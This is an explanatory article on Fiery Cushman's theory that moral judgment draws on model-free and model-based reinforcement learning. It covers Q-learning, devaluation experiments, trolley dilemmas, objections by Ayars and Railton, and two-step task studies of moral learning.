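# Model-Free and Model-Based Moral Judgment: Cushman's Theory and Its Use in Artificial Moral Cognition

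## What are model-free and model-based learning, and why apply them to morality?

Model-free and model-based learning are two families of algorithm from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards and punishments which actions to take. A model-free learner stores a value for each action in each situation and keeps no record of what the action leads to. A model-based learner builds a causal model of its world and chooses actions by their predicted outcomes. In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed that people learn in both ways and that moral judgment draws on both. Crockett (2013) independently made a similar proposal in *Models of morality*, adding a third system of reflex-like responses. Both psychologists were trying to explain a puzzle about how people judge harm.

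### The trolley problem and the emotion theory

A runaway trolley is heading for five workers. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead. In the push case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Both actions kill one person and save five, but in the early studies a large majority of people approved of diverting the trolley and only a small minority approved of pushing the man. Refusing to push is the rule option, the choice prescribed by a moral rule, in this case a rule against killing. Pushing is the cost-benefit option, the choice that seems to do the least harm overall.

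Newer data show that "few would push" is too strong. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a popular website. Averaged across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice one person in the switch case and 51% in the push case. The visitors selected themselves, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so 51% is a poor estimate for the world's population. The gap between the two cases is much more reliable because it appeared in all 42 countries.

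The best-known explanation came from the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues in 2001. On their account, the thought of harming someone at close quarters triggers an automatic emotional reaction against doing so, while slower, controlled reasoning favors saving the larger number. The switch case engages mainly the reasoning, while the push case engages both, which would explain why people judge the push case differently and find it harder. One piece of supporting evidence is that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region that helps bring emotion into decisions, approve of harming someone to save the larger number in push-like cases more often than other people do.

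Cushman accepted that two processes were at work but thought "emotion against reasoning" was the wrong way to describe them, for two reasons. The first is that both responses involve motivation. Knowing that five is more than one doesn't motivate anyone to act unless they care about the lives being counted. The process that leads people to approve of pushing must therefore include some feeling, or at least some valuation, of its own.

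His other reason is that both responses require information processing. The mind has to distinguish the push case from the switch case before any aversion can start. Experiments had already shown that it matters whether the agent uses bodily force on the victim and whether the victim's death is a means of saving the others or a side effect. Awad and colleagues' survey also included an intermediate case, in which the bystander diverts the trolley onto a loop of track where one worker's body stops it before it can reach the five. Nobody touches the worker. Approval averaged 72%, nine points below the switch case and 21 above the push case. The comparison is imperfect because people disagree about whether the death on the loop is intended. Still, a reaction that shifts with the causal role of a death depends on a fairly detailed analysis of the action.

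Cushman instead distinguished action-based value, which attaches to a kind of action, such as hitting someone, from outcome-based value, which attaches to the action's expected results, such as a broken nose. Both involve feeling and information processing. Computer scientists had already worked out in detail how a learner could acquire either kind of value.

### Two learners in a gridworld

Cushman's teaching example is a gridworld, a simple simulated environment in which an agent moves north, south, east or west, one square at a time, and collects rewards. Each move brings a small negative reward, and reaching the goal square brings a large positive one. The agent plays many rounds, always from the same starting square. The reward function sets how much reward each event gives.

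A model-based agent records, as it explores, which moves each square allows, where each move leads and what reward follows. For example, it might record that moving south from square 1 leads to square 6 and loses one point. To choose a move, the agent combines these records into possible routes, adds up the reward along each, and takes the first move of the best one. This is close to what people usually mean by planning. It can take a lot of computation, because with four moves open at every square, there are 4¹⁰, or more than a million, different sequences of ten moves.

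A model-free agent has no such map. For each square, it stores one number per move, such as +1 for south and −1 for west, and it tends to make the move with the highest number. It cannot look ahead because it doesn't store which square each move leads to.

Those numbers come from prediction errors, the differences between the reward received and the reward expected. In Cushman's example, an agent expects an action to be worth 1.3 and receives 2.0. The error is 0.7, and the agent raises its estimate by a fraction of that, to 1.5. Over many repetitions, these corrections keep the estimate near the action's average reward, without the agent having to store past results. If an action yields 1 on half the trials and 0 on the rest, its stored value will hover around 0.5.

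This is not yet enough for the gridworld, where the reward arrives only at the end and the first move may be a dozen squares away from it. Model-free algorithms get around the delay by treating the value of the next situation as if it were itself a reward. One standard version is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. After every move the agent applies this rule:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

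In this equation, s is the situation the agent was in (its square), a is the action it took, and Q(s,a) is the value it has stored for taking that action there. The arrow means "replace the old value with". The reward just received is r. The new situation is s′, a′ stands for any action available in it, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest value stored for any of those actions. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the agent corrects in one update. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards relative to immediate ones. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, which now counts the value of the next situation as part of what the agent received.

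Value spreads backwards from the goal over repeated runs. Suppose the goal is at the east end of a corridor and gives a reward of 10. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 1, with no penalty for moving and every stored value starting at 0. The first time the agent steps east into the goal, the value of "east" in the square next to the goal becomes 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. "East" one square earlier is still worth 0, because the agent made that move before it had found the reward. On the next run, stepping east from the earlier square brings no reward but leads to a square where "east" is now worth 5, so the earlier value becomes 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 5 − 0) = 2.5.

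The agent now makes three runs, after which the goal stops giving a reward. The table shows the stored values after each run, assuming the agent always goes east.

| Run | Reward at the goal | "East", one square earlier | "East", next to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 6.88 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.63 | 2.19 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.91 | 1.09 |

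On run 4 the reward is gone, but the value of "east" in the earlier square still rises. This is because the agent updates that value when it reaches the next square, where "east" is still valued at 8.75, and only afterwards finds the goal empty. The effect of the missing reward then spreads back along the corridor one square per run, and meanwhile the agent keeps heading east. Because moves in this corridor carry no penalty, the values shrink towards zero without ever reaching it, so the agent would go on preferring "east" to any move still stored at 0. A small penalty for each move, as in Cushman's grid, would eventually reverse that preference.

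A model-based agent doesn't need these wasted runs, as long as its model registers the change. If we place it on the goal square and it finds no reward there, it can change one entry in its model from 10 to 0. In its next calculation, every route that ends at the goal loses its value, and the agent immediately takes any better alternative. The same visit would not change the model-free agent's behavior, because it made no move to get there and so has no stored value to correct.

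### Food that the animal no longer wants

Psychologists use the same logic to find out which kind of learning controls an animal's behavior. In a devaluation test, an animal learns to press a lever for food, the experimenter makes the food less desirable, and the animal is then given the lever again. The lever delivers no food during the test, so the animal cannot learn from new experience that pressing now leads to something less desirable. If it presses less from the start, it must be linking the lever to the food and taking the food's lower value into account. If it presses as much as before, it seems to have attached value to the pressing itself.

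Cushman's example was a 1995 study, *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, in which Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues taught hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets and then tested them when they were less hungry. The drop in hunger had no detectable effect on their pressing unless the rats had already eaten the pellets in a less hungry state. A rat could have an accurate model linking lever to pellet and still press, if it has never learned that pellets are worth less to it when it is less hungry. So persistent pressing alone is weak evidence of model-free control.

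Comparing animals with different amounts of training gives a better test, because both groups have the same chance to learn what the food is worth. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, taught 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After early training, one group spent two days on the final reward schedule and the other spent seven. Before each test, the mice drank freely for 45 minutes. On one day they drank the flavor they had worked for, and on another day they drank the other flavor, to control for fullness. The briefly trained mice pressed much less after drinking the flavor they had worked for, while the overtrained mice pressed about equally on both days. When the researchers suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a deep brain region that earlier work had tied to habits, the overtrained mice became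 sensitive to the drink's value again.

This result has been difficult to reproduce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) describes five failed attempts to produce habits in human volunteers. Long training did not reduce their sensitivity to devaluation. The tasks may be partly responsible, since telling people that an abstract reward has lost its worth could itself prompt them to think about goals. Because of these failures, the clearest demonstration of model-free control comes from rodents, while Cushman's theory is about humans.

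### What each kind of learning costs

Model-free choice takes little computation but is inflexible. The agent looks up a few stored values and acts on them, and only new experience changes those values. Model-based choice is more flexible but also more demanding, since the agent has to store a model, keep it accurate and search through it. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, points out that every extra step adds another chance to make a mistake, so a model-based agent can do worse than a model-free one in a stable world.

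Model-free and model-based learning differ in whether the choice depends on predicted outcomes. Speed is at best a rough guide to which one is being used. Greene accepts that model-free learning is fast and unconscious, but qualifies the claim that model-based learning is slow and deliberate. A rat finding its way by a mental map is using a model, presumably without anything like deliberation, and some human intuitions could work the same way.

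Brain recordings gave researchers reason to think these algorithms might describe how animals learn. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that most of the dopamine neurons recorded in macaques fired at an unexpected reward, did not respond to a fully expected one, and fired less when an expected reward did not come. This pattern resembles a prediction error. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, rank the finding among the most replicated in neuroscience, but they also describe dopamine signals unrelated to reward value, and they expect researchers either to improve the standard account substantially or to abandon it.

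### Why morality might work this way

Cushman matched the two halves of moral judgment to the two kinds of learning, pairing action-based value with model-free learning and outcome-based value with model-based learning. The match is not obvious, because either kind of learner can work with rewards for outcomes, such as having food in one's belly, or for actions, such as putting food in one's mouth. Past outcomes also shape a model-free learner's values, as in the corridor example. Cushman's claim is that, at the moment of choice, a model-free learner relies on a value tied to the action, while a model-based learner relies on the outcomes it predicts.

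Reward learning can help explain morality only if it responds to more than food and money. Some evidence suggests that it does, since smiles, frowns and social approval produce brain signals like those for money and juice. A child whose pushing leads to tears and scolding could then come to attach a negative value to pushing. Cushman traces the reluctance to push the man off the footbridge to such a value.

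The proposal changed Greene's view of where the reaction against close-up harm comes from. Greene had earlier suggested that it was a specialized response with an innate basis, but by 2017 was increasingly convinced that learning plays the dominant role and that any genetic influence probably works through general-purpose systems. This affects how far anyone should trust the reaction, because a learned value summarizes the situations in which a person acquired it. It can mislead when an action's usual consequences no longer follow, much as the value of "east" misled the agent in the corridor once the goal no longer gave a reward.

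## How does Cushman's theory explain moral judgments, and what are the objections?

Cushman's theory treats a moral dilemma as a conflict between two estimates of value. In the push case, a model-based calculation compares one death with five and favors pushing, while a negative model-free value for pushing people counts against it. The calculation favors the option that saves more lives only for someone who cares mainly about lives and values each one roughly equally. As Cushman acknowledged, a model-based learner could instead give more weight to reputation, the law or people close by.

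### Four patterns of judgment

The switch case produces less conflict because flipping a switch doesn't usually hurt anyone, so most people attach no strong negative value to it. Earlier theories explained the difference between the cases by physical contact or bodily force. On Cushman's account, contact and force matter because they are typical of harmful acts. This leads to the new prediction that pushing the man with one's hands should seem worse than pushing him with one's buttocks, even when contact and force are equal. An action's value also depends on the situation. Swinging a hammer can have a positive value when the target is a nail and a negative one when it is a shin, just as "east" can be a good move in one square of a gridworld and a bad one in another.

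Fewer people accept diverting the trolley onto the loop, where the worker's death is a means of saving the others, than onto the side track, where it is a side effect. A value attached to flipping switches cannot explain this difference, because both cases involve flipping a switch. Cushman explains it by treating mental steps, such as choosing a goal, as actions. A model-free learner can store a value for choosing the goal of getting milk while making coffee, without storing what the milk is for. People may likewise learn a negative value for choosing the goal "harm a person", because choosing it has usually led to a victim's distress or a reprimand. Using the worker's body to stop the trolley requires adopting that goal, while sending the trolley down the side track requires only the goal "divert the trolley".

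The theory also tries to explain why most people think it worse to poison someone than to withhold an antidote. Cushman argues that model-free values attach mainly to the actions available in a situation and much less to doing nothing, so punishment makes an action seem bad without making inaction seem good. Condemning an omission would then take more deliberation about consequences. A 2012 brain-imaging study by Cushman and colleagues gives this some support. Condemnation of harmful omissions rose with activity in a brain network that researchers link to controlled thought, but condemnation of harmful actions did not.

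People also condemn acts they have never performed. Hardly anyone has shot a person, so the aversion to shooting cannot come from trial and error alone. Cushman proposes that people can acquire model-free values by watching others and by being told what happens. In fear experiments, volunteers who learned from other people that a signal came before a painful shock began to sweat slightly at the signal, as did volunteers who had felt the shock. The evidence that people learn about rewards by watching is weaker, because the brain's prediction-error signals seem to be smaller when people only watch. Crockett suggests that the model-based system can also simulate an action and its consequences, and that the model-free system learns from the simulated result.

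### Evidence for an aversion to actions

Cushman's most direct evidence comes from a 2012 study in which volunteers performed harmful-looking acts they knew were harmless. They hit a plastic pipe inside a trouser leg with a hammer, smacked a baby doll against a table and fired a heavy replica gun at the experimenter's face. Performing these acts constricted their blood vessels, a sign of aversion, more than watching someone else do the same things or making similar movements that looked harmless. Watching had no more effect than the harmless movements. If the reaction came from picturing an injury, watching should have triggered it as well, unless performers pictured the injury more vividly. The study is good evidence that people can feel averse to an act even when they know nobody will get hurt. It doesn't establish how people acquired the aversion or whether it affects their moral judgments.

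Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman used questionnaires to ask people how upset they would feel about harmless acts, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a fake knife, and about harmful events, such as seeing a football player break a leg. Aversion to the acts strongly predicted choosing the rule option in moral dilemmas, even when people answered the two questionnaires two years apart. Their aversion to the harmful events predicted this choice weakly or not at all. But the causation could run the other way, since people who take a rule against killing very seriously may dislike pretending to kill for that reason.

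Cushman also draws on a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using contraception. Many people call it wrong, look for a harm, and stick to their verdict after accepting that there was none. Cushman suggests that the verdict comes from action-based value, and that people then use model-based reasoning to search for outcomes that would justify it. But Cushman concedes that this example also shows a limit to the theory. The aversion to incest seems to depend partly on an evolved mechanism that responds to growing up together, so some action-based values don't come from model-free learning.

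Explicit rules are also hard for the theory to explain. A prohibition on lying or eating pork concerns a kind of action, yet people teach such rules in words and apply them with the controlled thought that Cushman associates with model-based learning. To reconcile this with his theory, he suggests that repeated use might turn a rule into a habit, or that people might learn a model-free value for the mental act of applying it.

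### Crockett's third system

Crockett calls the third, reflex-like system Pavlovian. People learn which events to expect, but their reactions are fixed. An expected reward prompts approach, and an expected harm prompts withdrawal or inaction. The thought of screams and gore could therefore hold people back from pushing even if they had learned nothing about pushing itself. The values from all three systems are added together, and the totals determine how likely each choice is.

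This third system also offers a different explanation of means and side effects. When people think through the consequences of an action, they may stop following a line of thought once it reaches something awful. Crockett calls this pruning. Suppose saving five people is worth +5 and one death −1, and that pruning halves the weight of the death and of everything that depends on it. In the switch case, saving the five doesn't depend on the death, so flipping the switch is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. Now suppose the switch instead opens a trapdoor that drops a man into the trolley's path. The rescue then depends on his death, so flipping the switch is worth only 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2. Without pruning, both would be worth 4.

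In this example, pruning makes the trapdoor less attractive but never worse than doing nothing, which has a value of 0. The theory still needs a learned aversion or a reflex against acting to explain why anyone refuses to use the trapdoor.

### Is aversion enough to make an act seem wrong?

Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, raised three objections to Cushman's theory. The first is that an aversion to an action need not lead to a judgment that the action is wrong. If Sam has coffee at the same café every morning until an armed robber threatens the customers there, he may dread cafés from then on, but he is unlikely to think that other people do wrong by visiting them. Similarly, the volunteers who smacked the doll found it unpleasant but presumably didn't think it immoral.

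This objection shows that model-free values cannot be the whole explanation. An action could have the same low stored value whether it had been followed by a robbery or by a child crying, so the value alone cannot distinguish "wrong" from "unpleasant". Ayars suggests that people also recognize that the act breaks a moral rule, and that the aversion makes the violation feel serious. This fits a 2009 finding by Greene and colleagues that bodily force made people judge a harm more severely only when the harm was intentional. Learned values could still help explain why pushing seems so bad, but the theory would lose some of its simplicity, since part of its appeal was that it seemed to need no moral rules in the mind.

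### Do people with different histories judge differently?

If past rewards and punishments shape moral judgment, people with different pasts should judge differently. Ayars found little sign of this in the research available in 2016. About 90% of people in one survey condemned pushing the man, and children as young as three did so too. Boys use and watch more physical violence than girls, so Ayars expected men to condemn pushing more. But among 8,778 online volunteers, men were slightly more willing than women to accept such sacrifices. The same survey found little or no difference between cultures or levels of education.

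These comparisons are weaker than they look. Awad and colleagues later found that people were about evenly split on pushing, although the samples differ. The prediction about men is also doubtful, because a model-free value reflects an action's average result, not how often someone has performed it. A boy whose rough play usually ends in laughter could acquire a milder aversion to pushing than a girl who rarely pushes anyone but is scolded each time.

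Learning also levels off with experience. Suppose that every push brings a result worth −1 and the learner corrects a fifth of the error each time. Starting from 0, the stored value reaches −0.89 after 10 pushes and −0.99 after 20, and further pushes barely change it. Two children with very different amounts of experience could therefore have almost the same aversion to pushing. Ayars anticipated a reply along these lines and asked for evidence that so little experience is enough. The request is fair because the reply makes the theory hard to test by comparing groups. A better test gives people different histories in the laboratory, as the 2025 experiments in the next section do.

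An earlier result counts against the prediction about typical harms. Greene and colleagues found in 2009 that people condemned pushing the man with a long pole about as much as pushing him by hand, although using a pole is unusual. This is only a small problem for Cushman, because the theory doesn't specify how closely an act must resemble a familiar one to share its value, so pushing with a pole may count as pushing.

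### Does intended harm have a worse history?

Cushman explains the difference between means and side effects by comparing the goal "harm a person" with the goal "divert the trolley". Ayars argues that this is the wrong comparison, because the person who diverts the trolley also knows that someone will die. The theory needs to explain why intended harm carries a more negative value than harm that is foreseen but unintended. Either model-free learning ignores foreseen side effects, or intended harm has led to worse results in the past.

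There is little evidence that model-free learning ignores side effects. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman themselves wrote that an aversion can attach to acts defined by their foreseen consequences. The best candidate for such evidence is a 2015 experiment in which Cushman and Morris had people choose between numbers. Choosing 1 or 3 usually led to a blue screen. Occasionally, choosing 1 led instead to a green screen and a large reward. People then became more likely to choose 3, although all it shared with 1 was that it usually led to blue. They seemed to have credited the reward to the goal "get to blue". But they both aimed for blue and foresaw it, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the goal from that of the foreseen outcome.

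In past cases, the victim suffered the same injury whether the harm was intended or only foreseen. Intended harm might bring more punishment, but Ayars replies that people rarely excuse foreseen harm in everyday life. For example, a child who pulls something off a crowded shelf, knowing that other things will fall and break, still gets into trouble. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because stored values are a matter of degree and the theory only needs side effects to bring less punishment on average. Neither Cushman nor Ayars offers data on how parents punish the two, so this part of the theory is unsupported but not refuted. Pruning avoids the problem because it depends on where the death falls in the chain of consequences, not on how such harms were punished before.

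### Can the theory fit any judgment?

Treating "harm a person" as an action lets the theory explain more judgments but makes it harder to test. Cushman needs such abstract actions to explain why people object to poisoning one person to save five, since few people have had bad experiences with putting things in drinks. But flipping the switch also counts as "kill a person", and pushing the man also counts as "save five lives". A theorist who could choose the description after seeing the judgment could explain almost any judgment. Counting the mental act of applying a rule as an action makes this problem worse, because model-free learning would then cover explicit rule-following too.

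Two restrictions would reduce this freedom. The first is to count only the goals that the agent must adopt to carry out the plan. This rules out describing the switch case as "kill a person", but it also commits Cushman to the disputed claim that side effects have no learned value of their own. The second is to require evidence that a goal's value changes with its history of reward, as the value of "get to blue" seemed to do in the number experiment. That experiment makes it more credible that goals have learned values, but it involved no harm, so we can't use it to determine which descriptions of a harmful act have learned values.

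### Intuitions from a causal model

In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) questioned whether quick moral reactions need to come from stored action values. They could instead come from a causal model that people cannot inspect, much as a native speaker can hear that a sentence is wrong without knowing the rule. Such a model would cover people as well as actions, including what an act suggests about the person who does it.

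To explore this, Railton polled students in an introductory ethics class about new cases. In Beckon, the agent gestures to a large man to step onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley. In Wave, the agent waves five workers off the track, knowing that another person will see the gesture and step into the trolley's path. In Bus, a suicide bomber is about to board a crowded bus, and the agent can save the passengers by pushing a large man onto him, killing both. The students also rated how much they would trust a friend who had acted in each case. Between 33 and 45 students answered each question.

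| Case | Thought the agent should act | Would trust the agent less |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 85% | 18% |
| Push | 41% | 78% |
| Wave | 87% | 13% |
| Beckon | 42% | 79% |
| Bus | 70% | 20% |

The gestures in Wave and Beckon are almost the same, yet students' approval of them differed by 45 percentage points. Trust fell most in the cases with the lowest approval. Although 41% of students thought pushing the man off the footbridge was the right thing to do, none would have trusted a friend more for doing it. Railton concludes that the students were judging the agent's character as well as the act, and cites studies in which people who favored pushing scored higher on measures of psychopathy.

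These were informal polls in which students saw the class's answers, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. Beckon is compatible with Cushman's theory, because the agent has to adopt the goal of harming the man. Bus is harder for the theory to explain, because most students approved even though the agent uses bodily force and uses a man as a means. Cushman could reply that people learn different values for violence against attackers, but the man on the bus is not an attacker. Bus also differs from the push case in many ways, including a shared threat from terrorism.

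Railton also asks why philosophers who have thought about trolley cases for years still judge pushing and switching differently, since model-free values should change with experience. One reply is that thinking about trolleys isn't experience of pushing people with good results, but Cushman and Crockett both allow model-free values to change without direct experience, through instruction or imagination. If instruction or imagination can create an aversion to shooting, we might expect years of imagining a push that saves five lives to weaken the aversion to pushing. A defender of the theory can answer this only by claiming that imagined cases affect model-free values much less than a lifetime of ordinary experience does.

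The incest story also has a model-based explanation. Railton compares it with a brother and sister who play Russian roulette for fun and come away unharmed, but whose choice was still wrong because it was reckless. People who mention pregnancy or psychological damage in the incest case may likewise be responding to real risks instead of inventing reasons afterwards. Railton still expects both kinds of learning to contribute to moral judgment, so he and Cushman disagree mainly about how much of intuition comes from stored action values.

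### Imagined agreement

Cushman has since worked on judgments that depend on neither a fixed rule nor the best total outcome. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), including Cushman, propose that people sometimes decide whether to break a rule by imagining what everyone affected would agree to if they could negotiate. The team calls this virtual bargaining.

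In their first study, a stranger offers a man named Hank money to damage his neighbor's property, for example by painting the neighbor's house blue. The researchers varied the offer from $100 to $1 million and asked 360 people about ten kinds of damage. Approval rose with the offer and fell with the amount other volunteers would have wanted as compensation. A strict rule against damaging other people's property would predict neither effect. But about 60% of participants rejected every offer they saw. Their answers fit both a rule and a strong action-based value, and the study doesn't distinguish between the two.

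A second study tested whether people cared about agreement or only about good results. Hank can earn $1 million by painting the house of a stranger, Steve, while another stranger, Carol, has had her house repainted by accident. Someone who wanted the money to do the most good would probably give it to charity, and someone who cared equally about both strangers would pay them equally. Of 163 participants, 42% wanted Hank to accept the offer and pay only Steve, whose agreement he would have needed. Another 42% wanted him to refuse, and 2% chose charity.

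Levine and colleagues deliberately used strange cases that people would have no ready-made answer for, so their results provide little evidence about how often people bargain in this way over familiar harms. But predicting what a neighbor would accept requires a model of the neighbor, and the answer can differ from the option with the greatest total benefit. Model-based moral thinking therefore need not lead to the cost-benefit option.

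## Do people learn morality in these two ways?

In most situations, a model-free learner and a model-based learner would make the same choice. If telling the truth goes well, for example, both have a reason to tell it again. So experimenters can test the theory by controlling what people experience and looking for choices that the two learners would make differently.

### The two-step task

Psychologists usually separate the two kinds of learning with the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. In a simple version, a player chooses between two spaceships. The green ship goes to the red planet on 70% of its flights and to the blue planet on the other 30%, while the yellow ship does the opposite. Each planet sometimes has treasure, and the chance of finding it drifts during the game, so the player has to keep learning. A flight to the ship's usual planet is called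 a common transition, and a flight to the other planet is called a rare transition.

Model-free and model-based learners choose differently only after a rare transition. Suppose the player takes the green ship, which makes a rare flight to the blue planet, and finds treasure there. A model-free learner raises the value of the green ship, because that choice came before the reward, and takes it again. A model-based learner concludes that the blue planet is worth visiting and switches to the yellow ship, which usually goes there.

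| Transition | Outcome | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Good | Repeats the choice | Repeats the choice |
| Common | Bad | Switches | Switches |
| Rare | Good | Repeats the choice | Switches |
| Rare | Bad | Switches | Repeats the choice |

People don't follow either column exactly, so researchers measure how often participants repeat a choice after each kind of result. If good outcomes make repetition more likely whichever transition preceded them, that is evidence of model-free learning, whereas an effect that depends on the transition is evidence of model-based learning. Both patterns usually appear in the same data.

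### Shocks for oneself and for a stranger

Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, replaced the treasure with painful electric shocks. They analyzed the choices of 36 adults, who each completed 272 trials in a brain scanner. A bad outcome meant a shock for the participant in half the trials and for a stranger in the same experiment in the other half. The researchers told participants that a tenth of the shocks would be real and delivered at the end of the session.

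Participants learned in both ways. The model-free effect was 0.77 standard deviations, fairly large by the usual conventions, and the model-based effect was 0.53, which is medium. Participants were somewhat more model-free when the stranger was at risk, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations (p = .027). When the team fitted a learning model to the choices, model-based learning received an average weight of 0.55 for the participant's own shocks and 0.45 for the stranger's. The difference arose mainly because people tended to abandon a choice that had just hurt the stranger, even if a rare transition had caused the shock.

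Lockwood and colleagues suggest that avoiding harm to others becomes automatic because people prioritize it. Another possible explanation is that people put less effort into planning for strangers. The team doesn't rule this out, but considers it unlikely because participants took equally long to choose for themselves and for the stranger, and the difference appeared only after painful outcomes.

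Later evidence makes the effort explanation more plausible, at least for rewards. In *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* (Huang, Du and Zhen, 2026), 92 adults earned points for themselves or for an anonymous future participant. Planning earns more points in this version of the task, but people relied on it less when the points went to someone else. They earned an average of 624 points for the other person and 662 for themselves. The gap in planning was smaller among people who generally gave more weight to others' interests. In Lockwood and colleagues' version, planning brought no advantage, so participants who planned less for the stranger did not expose that person to more shocks.

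The shock experiment shows that model-free learning can respond to another person's pain, which Cushman's theory requires. But the participants chose between abstract pictures and faced no moral dilemma. To connect their learning with their moral views, Lockwood and colleagues gave them two questionnaires. In the first, participants judged whether it is right to harm an innocent person to help several others. Those who rejected this more strongly tended to be more model-free when learning for the stranger (r = 0.37), as the theory predicts.

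The results of the second questionnaire fit the theory less well. Participants judged 23 violent acts that differed in how much suffering they would cause and how unpleasant they would be to perform. If model-free learning produces aversions to actions, the more model-free people should have paid more attention to how unpleasant the act would be to perform. Instead, several signs of model-free learning were associated with greater attention to the victim's suffering, and none was reliably related to attention to unpleasantness. Lockwood and colleagues point out that model-free learning responds directly to recent outcomes, so people who care more about suffering may also react more strongly when a choice has just caused some. The study had 36 participants, so the results of both questionnaires are tentative.

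### Do planners prefer the cost-benefit option?

Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, tested Cushman's link between model-based learning and the cost-benefit option on a larger scale. Four of their eight studies, with 1,096 participants in total, used a two-step task. Two used the spaceship game. In the other two, participants chose between doors leading to rooms where they gave imaginary shocks to a person whose face showed the pain. Months after participants did one of these tasks, the researchers asked them to judge 20 dilemmas.

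The dilemmas came in pairs, which allowed the team to measure concern for good results separately from reluctance to harm. One pair described sacrificing animals in experiments that could lead to either a life-saving drug or a skin cream. Someone who accepts the experiments only for the drug is responding to the benefits, while someone who rejects both seems reluctant to do the harm whatever the benefit. A single trolley case cannot separate these motives, since a person might push the man out of concern for the five or out of indifference to the one.

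The researchers combined the two-step results with tests and questionnaires about reasoning. People who reasoned more tended to show more concern for good outcomes, but they were no less reluctant to cause harm. For model-based learning in particular, Patil and colleagues describe the support as modest, and its strength varied with the version of the task.

This supports the model-based half of Cushman's pairing better than the model-free half. If model-free learning produces reluctance to harm, we might expect more model-free people to be more reluctant, but the combined results didn't support that. The prediction is loose, though, because a person's choices in a spaceship game may show how much they rely on stored values without showing whether they have learned a strong negative value for hurting people. Lockwood and colleagues' first questionnaire did show a link between model-free learning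 and rejecting harm, but its questions set harm against benefits, so a person could reject the harm because they cared less about the benefits.

### A moral dilemma in two steps

In both sets of experiments, the choices people learned about had no moral content of their own. In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025), including Cushman, made the first step a moral dilemma. They wanted to know how people learn whether to follow moral rules or to weigh costs and benefits. They treated these as two strategies that could each acquire a value from its results.

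Participants imagined working for a railroad company as a runaway wagon full of explosives and dangerous germs approached a junction. The left track led to a city's reservoir, where the wagon would probably explode and infect about 100 people, of whom about two would die. The right track was closed, and the wagon would probably kill a colleague working there. The company required employees to obey closure signs, so the reservoir was the rule option and the closed track was the cost-benefit option. Both options required action, so a preference for doing nothing could not influence the choice.

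A faulty computer then carried out the decision. It sent the wagon down the chosen track 70% of the time and down the other track 30% of the time, and the participant saw which track the wagon took. Either track could lead to a good outcome, with nobody hurt, or a bad one. The chance of a good outcome on each track started at 50% and drifted between 25% and 75%.

Under the learning equations, one trial can push the two kinds of learner in opposite directions. A good outcome counts as 1 and a bad one as −1, and after each trial the learner adjusts a stored value by a fraction α of the prediction error.

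The paper estimates the learning rate and starting values from each person's choices. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses a learning rate α of 0.5 and starts every value at 0. The participant chooses the cost-benefit option, the computer wrongly sends the wagon to the reservoir, and the wagon stays intact.

The model-free learner credits the strategy it used. The value of the cost-benefit option rises to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, while the rule option stays at 0. The model-based learner credits the place where the wagon ended up, so the reservoir rises to 0.5 and the closed track stays at 0. It then works out the value of each option from the chances of reaching each place:

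- Cost-benefit option: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15
- Rule option: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

The model-free learner now favors repeating the cost-benefit choice, and the model-based learner favors switching to the rule. Tahmasebi and colleagues assume that people add the two learners' values together, weighting the model-based values by w and the model-free values by 1 − w. People are then more likely to choose the option with the higher total. If w is 0.45, the totals are 0.34 for the cost-benefit option and 0.16 for the rule, so a person would lean towards repeating the cost-benefit choice. They would favor the rule only if w were above about 0.71.

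The experiment had 130 participants, who each made 125 decisions. The table shows how often they repeated their previous choice.

| Transition | After a good outcome | After a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 90.2% | 87.0% |
| Rare | 88.6% | 88.7% |

Overall, people repeated a choice more often after a good outcome (p = .023), which the team had specified in advance as the sign of model-free learning. The effect of the outcome also depended on the transition (p = .005), which is the sign of model-based learning. When the team fitted the equations to each person's choices, the average weight on model-based learning was 45%. About a quarter of people had a weight below 25%, and a tenth had one above 75%.

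These effects are small. Even after a common transition, a good outcome raised repetition by only about three percentage points. The same pattern could also come from people who thought "that wasn't my decision" whenever the computer made an error, and learned nothing from those trials. They would react to outcomes after common transitions but not after rare ones. The team's fitted models don't include this way of learning. Lockwood and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their own experiment, since behavior that looks model-free in a two-step task can come from someone using a different model of the task.

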